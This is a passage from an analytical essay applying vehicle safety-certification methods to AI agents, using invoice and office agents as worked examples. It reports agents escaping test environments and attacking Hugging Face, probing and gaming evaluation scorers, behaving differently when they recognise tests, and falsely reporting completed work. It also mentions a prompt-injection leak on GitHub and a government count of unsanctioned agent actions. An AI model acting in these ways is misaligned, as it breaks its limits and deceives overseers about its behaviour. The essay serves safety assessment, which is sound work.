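OpenAI was also slow to detect the departure. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), citing OpenAI's presentation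 at a security conference, reports that after its internal investigation the company asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials. It then learned that Hugging Face had already done so and that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis on the same day as the company's technical report, but OpenAI had commissioned it and limited it to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside analysis therefore starts well after the first warning signs, and the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on them.

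The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI was testing the models' skill at cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to do so. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also contends that the guardrails on the company's commercial systems would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but it is OpenAI's own judgment after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. The incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents will break out, but it still undermines the assumption that an agent will treat a boundary as fixed.

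CyberScoop reports that OpenAI regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The developer of an agent with an ODD therefore needs separate evidence that the agent is unlikely to try to leave it and that it would fail if it did. OpenAI's planned measures address both, and include stricter network and access controls, confined execution with several layers of defence, regular automated security tests, better monitoring, and further work on alignment in training.

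The company with the invoice agent can apply these lessons at moderate cost by running the payment checks on a machine the agent cannot reach, giving the agent no general internet connection, and hiring a security tester to attack the boundary with a more capable model than the one inside it. If the boundary withstands these attacks, premise 3 holds for this agent except for the content of its mail, where the safety case has to rely on limiting the damage. For the general office agent, the first half of the premise fails because internet access is part of the product. Even if everything else were perfectly isolated, the agent would still encounter pages, people and other agents that no ODD describes.

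## Open-ended tasks: when the user sets the function

If the developer confined the general office agent to one folder of 200 files, on a computer with no network, the user could still ask it to summarise the files, delete the duplicates, or adjust last year's accounts so that a bank will grant a loan. The environment is closed, but each request gives the agent a different function with different hazards. Premise 4, which requires a task fixed enough for engineers to list its hazards, can therefore fail even where premise 3 holds.

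A driverless taxi's surroundings vary endlessly, but its function is always the dynamic driving task. A passenger who enters a new address changes only the route. Driving includes several jobs, such as parking, merging and making way for ambulances, but engineers know these jobs before the first passenger gets in, and much the same criteria apply to all of them, above all that the car must not hit anyone. The office agent also has a single function, in the sense that it always carries out the user's instruction, but nobody can derive hazards from that function until the instruction arrives.

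### From the function to the hazard list

Vehicle hazard analysis begins with a list of functions, and every later step depends on that list. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) followed this process for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, analyzing a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One of their methods applies seven guidewords to each function: loss, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. For steering, "more than intended" could mean that the car turns so sharply it crosses the lane line, and "not requested" could mean that it swerves on a straight road. The analysts then decide which deviations are hazardous, rate each hazard, turn it into a safety goal and derive requirements from the goal.

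The resulting lists are long but finite. Brewer and colleagues used 48 operating scenarios for lane centering and 201 for conventional hydraulic brakes. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, describes a similar procedure for automated driving. Engineers divide the ODD into representative road segments and consider up to 36 pre-crash scenarios for each. Ten types of segment would give at most 360 combinations, which a team can work through.

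The guidewords describe deviations from what was intended, so applying them requires knowing the intention. For example, too much steering means more than the lane requires. For the general office agent, the developer's specification might be "carry out the user's instruction", and the user supplies the rest by typing "clear out the Henderson folder". If the agent deletes 90 files, that may be more than intended, less than intended or exactly right. SOTIF has the same difficulty because it also starts from a specification, which here would be mostly a sentence the user has just typed.

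### One rating for a car and one for an agent

ISO 26262 divides severity, exposure and controllability into numbered classes. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (which includes fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates the likelihood of the driving situation, not of the failure. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that controllability refers to control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

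The standard combines the three classes in a look-up table, which Brewer and colleagues reproduce. For classes of 1 and above, the table gives the same result as adding the numbers:

S + E + C = 10 → level D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; 6 or less → quality management

"Quality management" means that ordinary development practice is enough.

Suppose the lane-centering system loses power in a motorway bend at 110 km/h, and the car drifts towards the barrier. The crash could kill, so severity is S3. People often drive on motorways, so exposure is E4. If the driver is watching the road with both hands near the wheel, an analyst might choose C2, "normally controllable". The sum is 9, which gives level C.

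Brewer and colleagues separately assess the case of a driver who is reading messages, which they treat as foreseeable misuse of a Level 2 system, one that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They cite simulator studies in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual after less than an hour of automated driving. Other studies suggest that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road, during which the car travels about 300 metres. Controllability is then C3, the sum is 10 and the integrity level is D. For Levels 4 and 5, Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and assumed C3 throughout, since such a car may not have a steering wheel.

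Analysts may disagree about whether to rate a driver's chances of avoiding harm as C2 or C3, but that changes the result by only one level. The narrow subject also helps. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), a guide to these ratings from the engineering association SAE, covers only collision hazards from motion-control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

The invoice agent can also be rated once someone replaces the injury scale with a scale of financial loss. S1 could be a loss of less than $1,000, S2 a loss of up to $100,000, and S3 anything larger. A wrong payment of $5,000 would then be S2. The agent schedules payments every working day, so exposure is E4. The clerk caught 34 of the 40 wrong payments that auditors planted, which an assessor could rate C2 or C3. The result is level B or C, and the company can act on either.

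One hazard for the general office agent is that it deletes a file the user still needs. The file could be a note that takes ten minutes to rewrite or the only signed copy of a $2 million contract, so severity ranges from S1 to S3. Some users have the agent tidy folders every morning and others hardly ever do, so exposure ranges from E1 to E4. A user who notices at once can restore the file from a backup, but one who notices three months later may find that the backup has expired, so controllability ranges from C1 to C3. The sum of the three ratings can therefore fall anywhere on the scale, from 3 to 10.

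Brewer and colleagues give a hazard the worst rating that any of its scenarios produces. Under that rule, the deletion, sending an email, running a command and submitting a web form all get a D. When nearly everything gets a D, the ratings no longer help the developer decide where to work hardest. The developer could instead average over recorded use, but the average would describe last month's users. If accountants started using the agent in March, the exposure figures would be wrong by April even if the software hadn't changed.

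### Misuse of a product with no particular use

A driver who reads messages in a Level 2 car is misusing it, because the design relies on the driver to watch the road. The general office agent takes any instruction, so a user who asks it to rank job applicants by their photographs, or to work out a child's dose of medicine, is using it as intended. The term "reasonably foreseeable" is meant to limit what the developer has to consider, but it would set no limit here if the developer counted all such requests as foreseeable.

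Terms of use could restore the distinction between intended use and misuse. If the developer excludes medical dosing, a request for a dose is misuse. People will foreseeably make such requests anyway, so the agent has to handle them safely. But developers can exclude only the uses they think of, so a list of exclusions has the same gaps as a list of hazards. Indirect misuse is easier to foresee. A user who approves every request without reading it defeats the safeguard whether the agent is booking a flight or handling a contract, and the developer can plan for that without knowing the task.

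### Certifying one application at a time

The developer could certify the agent's applications instead of the general agent, as Khlaaf's argument from aircraft type certification implies. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) also limit *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* to agents with a specific task, because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) likewise starts from one use, a system that answers questions about military planning orders more than 100 pages long.

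For the office agent, the developer might assess 20 applications, including travel, filing and customer correspondence. A gate would then have to assign each instruction to one application or reject it. An instruction such as "move my flight to Friday and tell the client" involves both travel and correspondence. If the user is moving the flight because of a hospital appointment, the travel application needs that information, but the client should not receive it. Separate assessments of the two applications could both miss the leak of this information to the client. Twenty applications form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the developer must either assess many combinations or have the gate reject instructions that involve more than one application.

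This would suit a company whose staff repeat the same 20 tasks, but that company has bought a set of narrow agents that share one text box. People pay for a general agent largely so that it can do tasks nobody listed in advance, and the gate would block those.

### Analysing the tools instead of the tasks

Users can type any number of instructions, but the agent acts only through its tools, which the developer can count. Doshi and colleagues use the example of a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email to colleagues reveals the reason, even though there was no attacker and every tool worked.

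Doshi and colleagues' remedy is a set of rules that a program outside the agent checks before each tool call. Labels mark data as private or public. Some rules block a flow of data, such as sending private event details to people who are not attending. Others require an action, such as emailing every attendee after each change. A third group lets harmless actions proceed without asking, and the user must confirm the remaining cases. They tested the rules on a formal model, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found a leak without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test supports only the design, since they had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls, and the guarantee depends on correct labels.

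Rules on data flows can prevent harm that a tool-by-tool inspection misses, where each action is permitted but the sequence is harmful. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which instructions planted by an attacker led an agent to read files from a private project and publish their contents in a public one. The agent's tools permitted both actions. An agent that takes ten steps with ten tools can follow ten billion different sequences, too many to inspect individually. A single rule against moving private data to public places covers every sequence that would leak it.

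The office agent's command line weakens this approach considerably. It counts as one tool, but it can run any program, including one the agent has just written, so even a short list of tools can allow an unlimited number of actions. The rules also block legitimate work. A ban on emailing private files would stop a user from sending her tax papers to her accountant. She could confirm the exception, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests get used to them and grow tired of them. Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of autonomy and usefulness in exchange for a guarantee.

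Other harmful sequences involve no private data. The agent might promise a customer a Friday delivery and then, while following an instruction to cut transport costs, move the delivery to a cheaper van on Monday. It has permission to write to customers and to change bookings. A rule could require the agent to message the customer again after every change of date, but only if the developer had thought of deliveries.

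### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), begins with what must not happen. Analysts first list losses, such as death or property damage. They then identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Next, they diagram who controls what and what feedback the controllers receive. For each command in the diagram, they look for circumstances that make it unsafe, work out how those could arise, and write constraints to prevent them.

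Like SOTIF, the method covers accidents in which no component failed. In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When some of the cars rode a ferry in Washington state with their engines off, the device disabled them, and tow trucks had to pull them ashore.

STPA suits an open-ended agent because the list of losses does not grow with the list of tasks. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards. Four would cover much of what the office agent could do wrong: private information reaches someone who should not have it, the user owes something they never agreed to, the only copy of some data is lost, or somebody relies on false information from the agent. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, for example that private information must reach only people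 entitled to it.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Giving it can be hazardous, and so can failing to give it. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order. A continuous command, such as braking, can also stop too soon or last too long, but this does not apply to sending an email, which is over at once. The table works through sending an email for the office agent. Sending it twice counts as sending when the agent should not, because the circumstances of a command include what the agent has already done.

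| Action | Circumstances that make it unsafe | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sending | The agent has moved a meeting, and a guest is about to set off for it | The guest relies on the old time | Every change of time triggers a message to each guest |
| Sending | The message includes the user's medical reason for the change | Private information reaches colleagues | Messages about meetings omit reasons unless the user adds one |
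| Sending too early | The message offers a customer a price the user is still working out | The user owes a discount they never agreed to | No price goes out before the user has approved it |
| Sending too late | The agent accepts a supplier's offer the day after it expired, then reports a deal | The user relies on an order that does not exist | The agent checks the deadline and reports an expired offer |
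| Sending twice | An order for 50 chairs arrived, but the mail program returned an error and the agent tried again | The user owes for 100 chairs | The agent checks the sent mail before repeating a message |

In STPA, the analyst also works out how each case could come about. The agent sent the second order for chairs because its record of the mailbox was wrong. Leveson and Thomas call such a record a process model, meaning the controller's beliefs about the thing it controls. Ordinary software can prevent most duplicates by holding back any message identical to one sent in the past hour, whatever its subject. Protecting the price is harder because a program would have to recognise that "we could probably do 15% off" is an offer and determine whether the user has agreed to it, perhaps by telephone.

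Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete. But a command is unsafe only in particular circumstances, and the list of those circumstances may not be complete. Brewer and colleagues could enumerate them in their STPA. For the command to switch off lane centering, the circumstances include whether the driver has asked for it, how attentive the driver is, and whether other vehicle systems request it. If each of these has two values, there are eight combinations, and applying the six guidewords to each gives 48 cases to check. They also had to consider only one loss, a crash. The circumstances are harder to enumerate for a software agent that sends email, because whether an email is unsafe can depend on anything the user has ever promised the recipient.

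Studies that apply STPA to AI show the same limit. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. One hazard is that a report is emailed with validation errors still in it. A program can prevent this because the tool has one job and the errors are recorded. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) covers the most capable AI systems in general. One of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's capabilities and autonomy. This applies to every task, but a developer would need a way to measure safeguards, capabilities and autonomy before anyone could check it.

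*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out commands with the wrong timing or duration as particularly challenging when an AI system acts faster than the people who control it. If the office agent sends an email every three seconds and the user takes two minutes to notice a mistake, the agent will have sent 40 emails by then.

STPA is a worst-case method. It keeps an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, and it does not estimate how often the command will occur. The developer therefore doesn't need an exposure rating, which the office agent cannot have, but the resulting constraints are not ranked by importance. STPA can also miss harmful sequences. For example, the agent might answer three questions from a supplier's competitor, giving the quantity in one email, the total cost in another and the delivery charge in a third.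 Together, the answers reveal the supplier's confidential unit price. An analyst can write a constraint against this because earlier emails are part of the circumstances, but must first anticipate that someone might ask these questions.

### Judging the agent as a worker

Employers routinely handle open-ended tasks by giving a new office assistant a role, some training and a supervisor, without analysing the hazards of everything the assistant might do. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) ask how much of this practice could transfer to agents. They suggest an agent counterpart for each of twelve well-known causes of human error. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to a task that requires more text than the model can process, and distraction corresponds to input that draws the model away from its rules.

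Bellay and colleagues, from the research organisation Battelle, also describe two ways of managing human error. One is to train or discipline the person, and the other is to change the surroundings so that inevitable mistakes do less harm. They recommend the second for agents, with training of the model as only part of the answer. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

The idea of a role transfers fairly well from human assistants to agents. A sales manager's assistant might have authority to spend $500 but not to sign a contract, and permissions can enforce at least the spending limit on an agent. Training is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a person. Bellay and colleagues point out that a small change in wording can produce a large change in a model's behaviour, so good work on one task is a less reliable sign of good work on a similar one. An agent may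 also reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually accept it, or carry out a series of harmless-looking steps without considering their combined effect. A human assistant can make the second mistake too, but may grow suspicious when a stranger's questions build on one another.

An agent is harder to supervise when its reports are unreliable. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes only the first and last steps of a five-step cyberattack but reports completing all five. A supervisor therefore has to check the mail server and the files instead of asking the agent what it did, but an agent can produce more work in an hour than a supervisor can check in a day.

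A learner driver can get a licence after a fairly short road test because the examiner can assume a lifetime's experience of moving among other people, as well as a wish to stay alive and avoid legal trouble. A driverless taxi might pass the same test, but those assumptions would not apply to it, and the result would not count as a safety case under UL 4600. Similarly, a certificate based on an agent's role could confirm what authority and supervision the agent has, but would be weak evidence of how it will behave on a new task.

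Together, the four replies would allow a more limited product. The office agent could take any instruction, but it could only read files and write drafts, and a separate program would block it from sending, deleting, buying or running code. Applications that had passed their own assessment, such as travel booking, would be allowed the actions they need. Outside those applications, the agent could still draft anything, but the user would have to take any action, such as sending an email. Even a draft can mislead the person who relies on it. Premise 4 holds for the invoice agent and for each application assessed in this way. It fails for the general office agent that buyers want, because the developer can list the losses to prevent but not the circumstances in which a permitted action will cause them.

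## Acceptable risk and how much testing can show

Even if engineers listed every hazard of the invoice agent, the company would still have to set an acceptance criterion, the number of wrong payments it can tolerate, and find out whether the agent makes fewer. Premise 5 holds if testing can show that the residual risk is below that criterion, preferably before the agent has lost much money.

### What counts as safe enough

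ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical limit on risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that it is also too weak a standard, because a car can be not quite dangerous enough to recall and still not be acceptably safe, just as something can be free of poison and still not be edible.

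The finance director can apply the definition to the invoice agent fairly easily, because most of the money at risk belongs to the company. A limit of $500,000 a year in wrong payments is a business decision, like a shop's allowance for theft. The general office agent can also harm people who never agreed to any level of risk, such as customers whose addresses it might leak, so a limit chosen by the agent's owner doesn't settle what risk is reasonable for those people.

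Many developers prefer a comparative standard, which safety engineers call a positive risk balance, under which the machine should do less harm than the people it replaces. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

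Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes a dispute over whether such figures are enough. A neurosurgeon argues that they create a duty to expand driverless cars quickly, just as doctors end a trial early when a treatment is clearly working. Another commentator, who co-wrote a book on driverless cars, replies that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. But drug trials do compare deaths with and without the drug, which weakens this reply. A better objection is that pedestrians near a test vehicle, unlike patients in a drug trial, haven't chosen to take part.

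*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, would make the comparison with human drivers only one of several requirements. It defines a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders impose on risk or on some other aspect of the system. A system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets all of its constraints. If driverless cars halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, the risk balance would be positive, but many people would still reject the cars. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study had found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, the manufacturer would still have programmed the system to break the law.

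Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some constraints might reduce net safety, because they can rule out the design with the fewest deaths overall. Their definition also leaves open what happens when two groups of stakeholders demand incompatible things. But for software agents, constraints have a practical advantage over a comparison of averages, because an ordinary program can enforce some of them at every step. For example, a program can block payments to any account that is not on an approved list without data on how often bookkeepers make mistakes.

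Constraints can also rule out behaviour that an average would hide. One condition for acceptable safety in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) is that a vehicle shows no behaviour that would justify a recall, even if its net risk is acceptable. An invoice agent would fail an equivalent condition if it sometimes recorded checks it had not performed, even if it lost less money than the bookkeepers.

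### A human baseline for an agent

Establishing a human baseline takes a lot of work even for cars. Waymo takes human crashes from police records and counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts the rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The Insurance Institute instead had to discount automated-vehicle crashes, because companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't. It judged that a reasonable person would have gone to the police about only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles.

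The average driver may also be the wrong standard. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, cites figures showing that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. A driverless car could therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one.

The invoice is the natural unit of exposure for the invoice agent, but the choice of unit can change how the agent compares with people. Suppose four bookkeepers each handle 100 invoices a day and wrongly approve one in 500, while the agent handles all 400 and wrongly approves one in 1,000. The agent makes half as many errors per invoice. It looks worse per worker, because it makes an error every two and a half days, while each bookkeeper makes one every five days. Its errors might also cost more than those of all four bookkeepers combined. If bookkeepers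 take extra care with large bills, their 200 errors a year might average $400 and cost $80,000. The agent's 100 errors could cost $500,000 if they were all at the $5,000 limit.

The company probably doesn't know its bookkeepers' true error rate either, because its records contain only the mistakes somebody noticed. It could measure the rate by planting wrong invoices among the real ones, as the auditors did with the clerk. Leaked data and damaged systems are harder to compare with human performance.

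| Harm | Possible unit of exposure | Possible human baseline | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money | One invoice, or $1,000 paid | Bookkeepers' error rate on planted invoices | A few large losses can outweigh many small ones |
| Leaked data | One outgoing message | Messages that staff send to the wrong person | One message can contain one address or 50,000 |
| Damaged systems | One command that changes something | Outages caused by administrators | An agent can repeat a bad command on 200 servers before anyone notices |

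No single unit would work for the general office agent. One request might take ten seconds and another three hours, and a rate per request would count them equally. A rate per hour would make a slower agent look safer. The developer could publish a rate for each kind of harm, but would then have to decide whether one fewer leak makes up for two more outages. The people whose data leaked might not accept the developer's answer, so separate limits for each kind of harm are easier to defend than a total.

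### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied its own acceptance criterion when it decided in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

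Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. Greater persistence conflicted with staying within authorised limits, and OpenAI had to choose between them. If the company had added up gains and losses, this improvement might have outweighed the losses. It seems instead to have treated scope and honest reporting roughly as Koopman treats constraints, which a system must meet however well it does elsewhere.

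Abandoning a launch planned for October had an obvious commercial cost, so there is reason to take the decision seriously, but it has gaps as a model for certification. The press accounts give no threshold and don't identify the two evaluations, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the model fell short or whether the next one will be held to the same standard. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also useful only if the predecessor was acceptable. A certificate would require the developer to write down limits before testing, which is easier for the company with the invoice agent than for OpenAI because it has only one use to consider.

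### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 organises the search for evidence by sorting scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. For the invoice agent, an ordinary one-page bill belongs in area 1, known and safe. A credit note with its amount in brackets belongs in area 2, known and unsafe, until the developer fixes the PDF converter. The invoice with hidden white text was in area 3, unknown and unsafe, until the assessor thought of it. Area 4, unknown and safe, might include a bill in an unusual typeface that nobody has tried but the agent would read correctly.

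*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains how the standard's tests relate to these areas. Verification concentrates on area 2, to find the boundary between failure and safe operation. A tester might shrink the print on an invoice one point at a time until the agent misreads the total. Validation concentrates on area 3, to find dangerous scenarios that the engineers have not tested. Once found, a scenario moves to area 2. A design change or a narrower ODD can then move it to area 1 or exclude it from use.

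The developer aims to shrink both unsafe areas until the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion. For area 2, the developer can track progress by crossing known scenarios off a list. Because the scenarios in area 3 are unknown, the developer can only estimate statistically how often the system will encounter one.

The risk from an area depends on how often its scenarios occur, not how many there are. A single trick that a fraudster discovers and uses every week adds a great deal of risk, while a million strange invoices that will never arrive add none.

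### What an error-free record can show

Suppose each invoice has the same probability p of a wrong payment, independently of the others. The probability that n invoices in a row produce no error is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this probability is only 5%, an error-free run of n invoices would be surprising for an agent with error rate p. After seeing such a run, a statistician can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

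n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

Kalra and Paddock used this formula in 2016 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The table lists their result with two claims about the invoice agent.

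| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| Fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000 invoices | About 3,000 invoices | 7.5 working days at 400 a day |
| Fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000 invoices | About 300,000 invoices | 750 working days, or three years |

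These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during testing, and real systems fail. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. They point out that better systems are harder to assess because there are fewer events to count. The amount of testing also depends on the required confidence. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would reduce the 300,000 invoices to about 69,000, but an agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

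Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million, but those miles included at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in this comparison because RAND's human figure includes deaths regardless of fault. With exactly one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. Waymo's mileage would then rule out only rates above about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is not enough to show that its cars match the human figure of 1.09.

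The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by its human benchmark. But a decade after RAND's study, the mileage of a large fleet still can't settle the question of deaths on its own. Waymo says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and treats the crash data as later confirmation.

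The trial of the invoice agent produced three wrong approvals in 10,000 archived invoices. With three errors, the number in the formula is about 7.8, so the trial rules out error rates above 0.78 in 1,000. This meets the finance director's limit of one in 1,000, but two more errors would have raised the bound to 1.05 in 1,000, above the limit.

Software has a considerable advantage over cars here because the company can run 50 copies of the agent on old invoices overnight instead of waiting three years for 300,000 results. But someone has to know the correct answer for each invoice. If a bookkeeper needs a minute per invoice, checking 300,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. An archive that large would also go back three years at this company, to suppliers and invoice layouts that may no longer exist.

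### Repeated errors, changed conditions and rare cases

The formula is valid only if one trial gives no information about the next. This is often untrue of agents, whose errors tend to recur with the same supplier. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers who each send 100 invoices a year. In a test, the agent processes 10,000 invoices from 200 randomly chosen suppliers without an error. If it reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the test amounts to only 200 observations. As many as 13 of the other suppliers could use a layout that the agent misreads, since a random sample of 200 would miss all 13 just over 5% of the time. The agent would then make 1,300 wrong payments a year, while the limit is 100.

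The company can reduce this problem by testing a few invoices from every supplier instead of many from only some of them. But it cannot do this for suppliers who have not yet signed a contract.

RAND's reasoning also assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same, as Strigini (2025) explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post defending that reasoning. This assumption is doubtful for Waymo's 271 million miles, which span several cities that Waymo entered at different times, and more doubtful for an agent. If the company running the agent switched to a new language model once a year, three years of error-free payments would be split among three different agents, none of which would have reached 300,000 payments.

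The test set may differ from real use even on the first day. Bookkeepers archive the invoices they managed to process, so unreadable invoices and abandoned disputes may be missing. Staff may also use the agent differently once they trust it, for instance by forwarding awkward bills they used to handle themselves. The agent's workload would then no longer match the 10,000 archived invoices.

Rare cases also cause trouble when there are many different ones. If 10,000 different oddities each turn up once in ten million invoices and always cause a wrong payment, together they cause one wrong payment in 1,000 invoices. A test on 100,000 invoices would find about 100 of these oddities, nearly all of them different. Fixing all of those would lower the error rate by only 1%, because 9,900 oddities would remain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls such a distribution heavy-tailed and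 warns that the approach in ISO 21448 may not work for it, since that approach assumes a developer can find and reduce enough of the danger before release. UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty at release and requires the manufacturer to keep measuring afterwards.

Oddities are easier to handle if they share a cause. A hundred strange layouts might all confuse the agent because it mistakes the largest number on the page for the total. A program that compares the amount with the purchase order would catch all hundred errors, and most of those caused by strange layouts nobody has seen. Fixing a general weakness can therefore remove much more risk than fixing the cases a test reveals.

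### Tests that a model recognises or exploits

Statistical testing also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a model that detects tests may behave differently. Tests are often easy to detect from details such as company names like "Acme", mailboxes with only a few messages, and same-day deadlines.

Suppose a developer runs 1,072 scenarios and finds no failures. By the formula, the failure rate in such scenarios is below about 0.28%. But suppose the model recognises nine in ten of them as tests and never fails when it does. Then only about 107 scenarios provide evidence about its behaviour at work, and the bound rises to about 2.8%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about unobserved work, however many there are. The developer usually can't tell which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without showing it in its answer.

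The company with the invoice agent can avoid much of the problem by testing on real mail. Each day, the agent can process the same invoices as the bookkeepers, without the power to pay, and the company can compare the results. The model might still detect that its payment tool never moves any money. Real mail won't work for testing the most dangerous situations, because nobody can wait for a real theft or commit one as a test.

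A model can also exploit the scoring. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60 as intended, fails 20, and in the last 20 gets the scoring program to accept a result that does not do the job. Its success rate is 80% if the testers trust the program, 60% if they count those last 20 as failures, and 75% if they exclude them. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, published three values instead of one for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider them robust. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack concluded that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

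For a safety case, the testers should decide in advance how to count runs in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They should normally count them as failures, because the agent might also satisfy the program that checks invoices without doing the work. Keeping the scorer on a separate machine makes it harder to exploit, but a scorer that accepts wrong answers can produce misleading results even if no agent exploits it. The testers therefore need to check a sample of the passes by hand as well as the failures.

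### Unsanctioned actions in government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a more direct measurement in August 2026. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to about 15%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the differences between the test conditions and ordinary use. It would also be too narrow if many of the runs shared the same few situations.

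An invoice company could not conclude from this result that its agent will take an unsanctioned action once in every 12 batches, because the rate in an office is still unknown. But ten cases are more than enough to refute a claim that agents never exceed their instructions.

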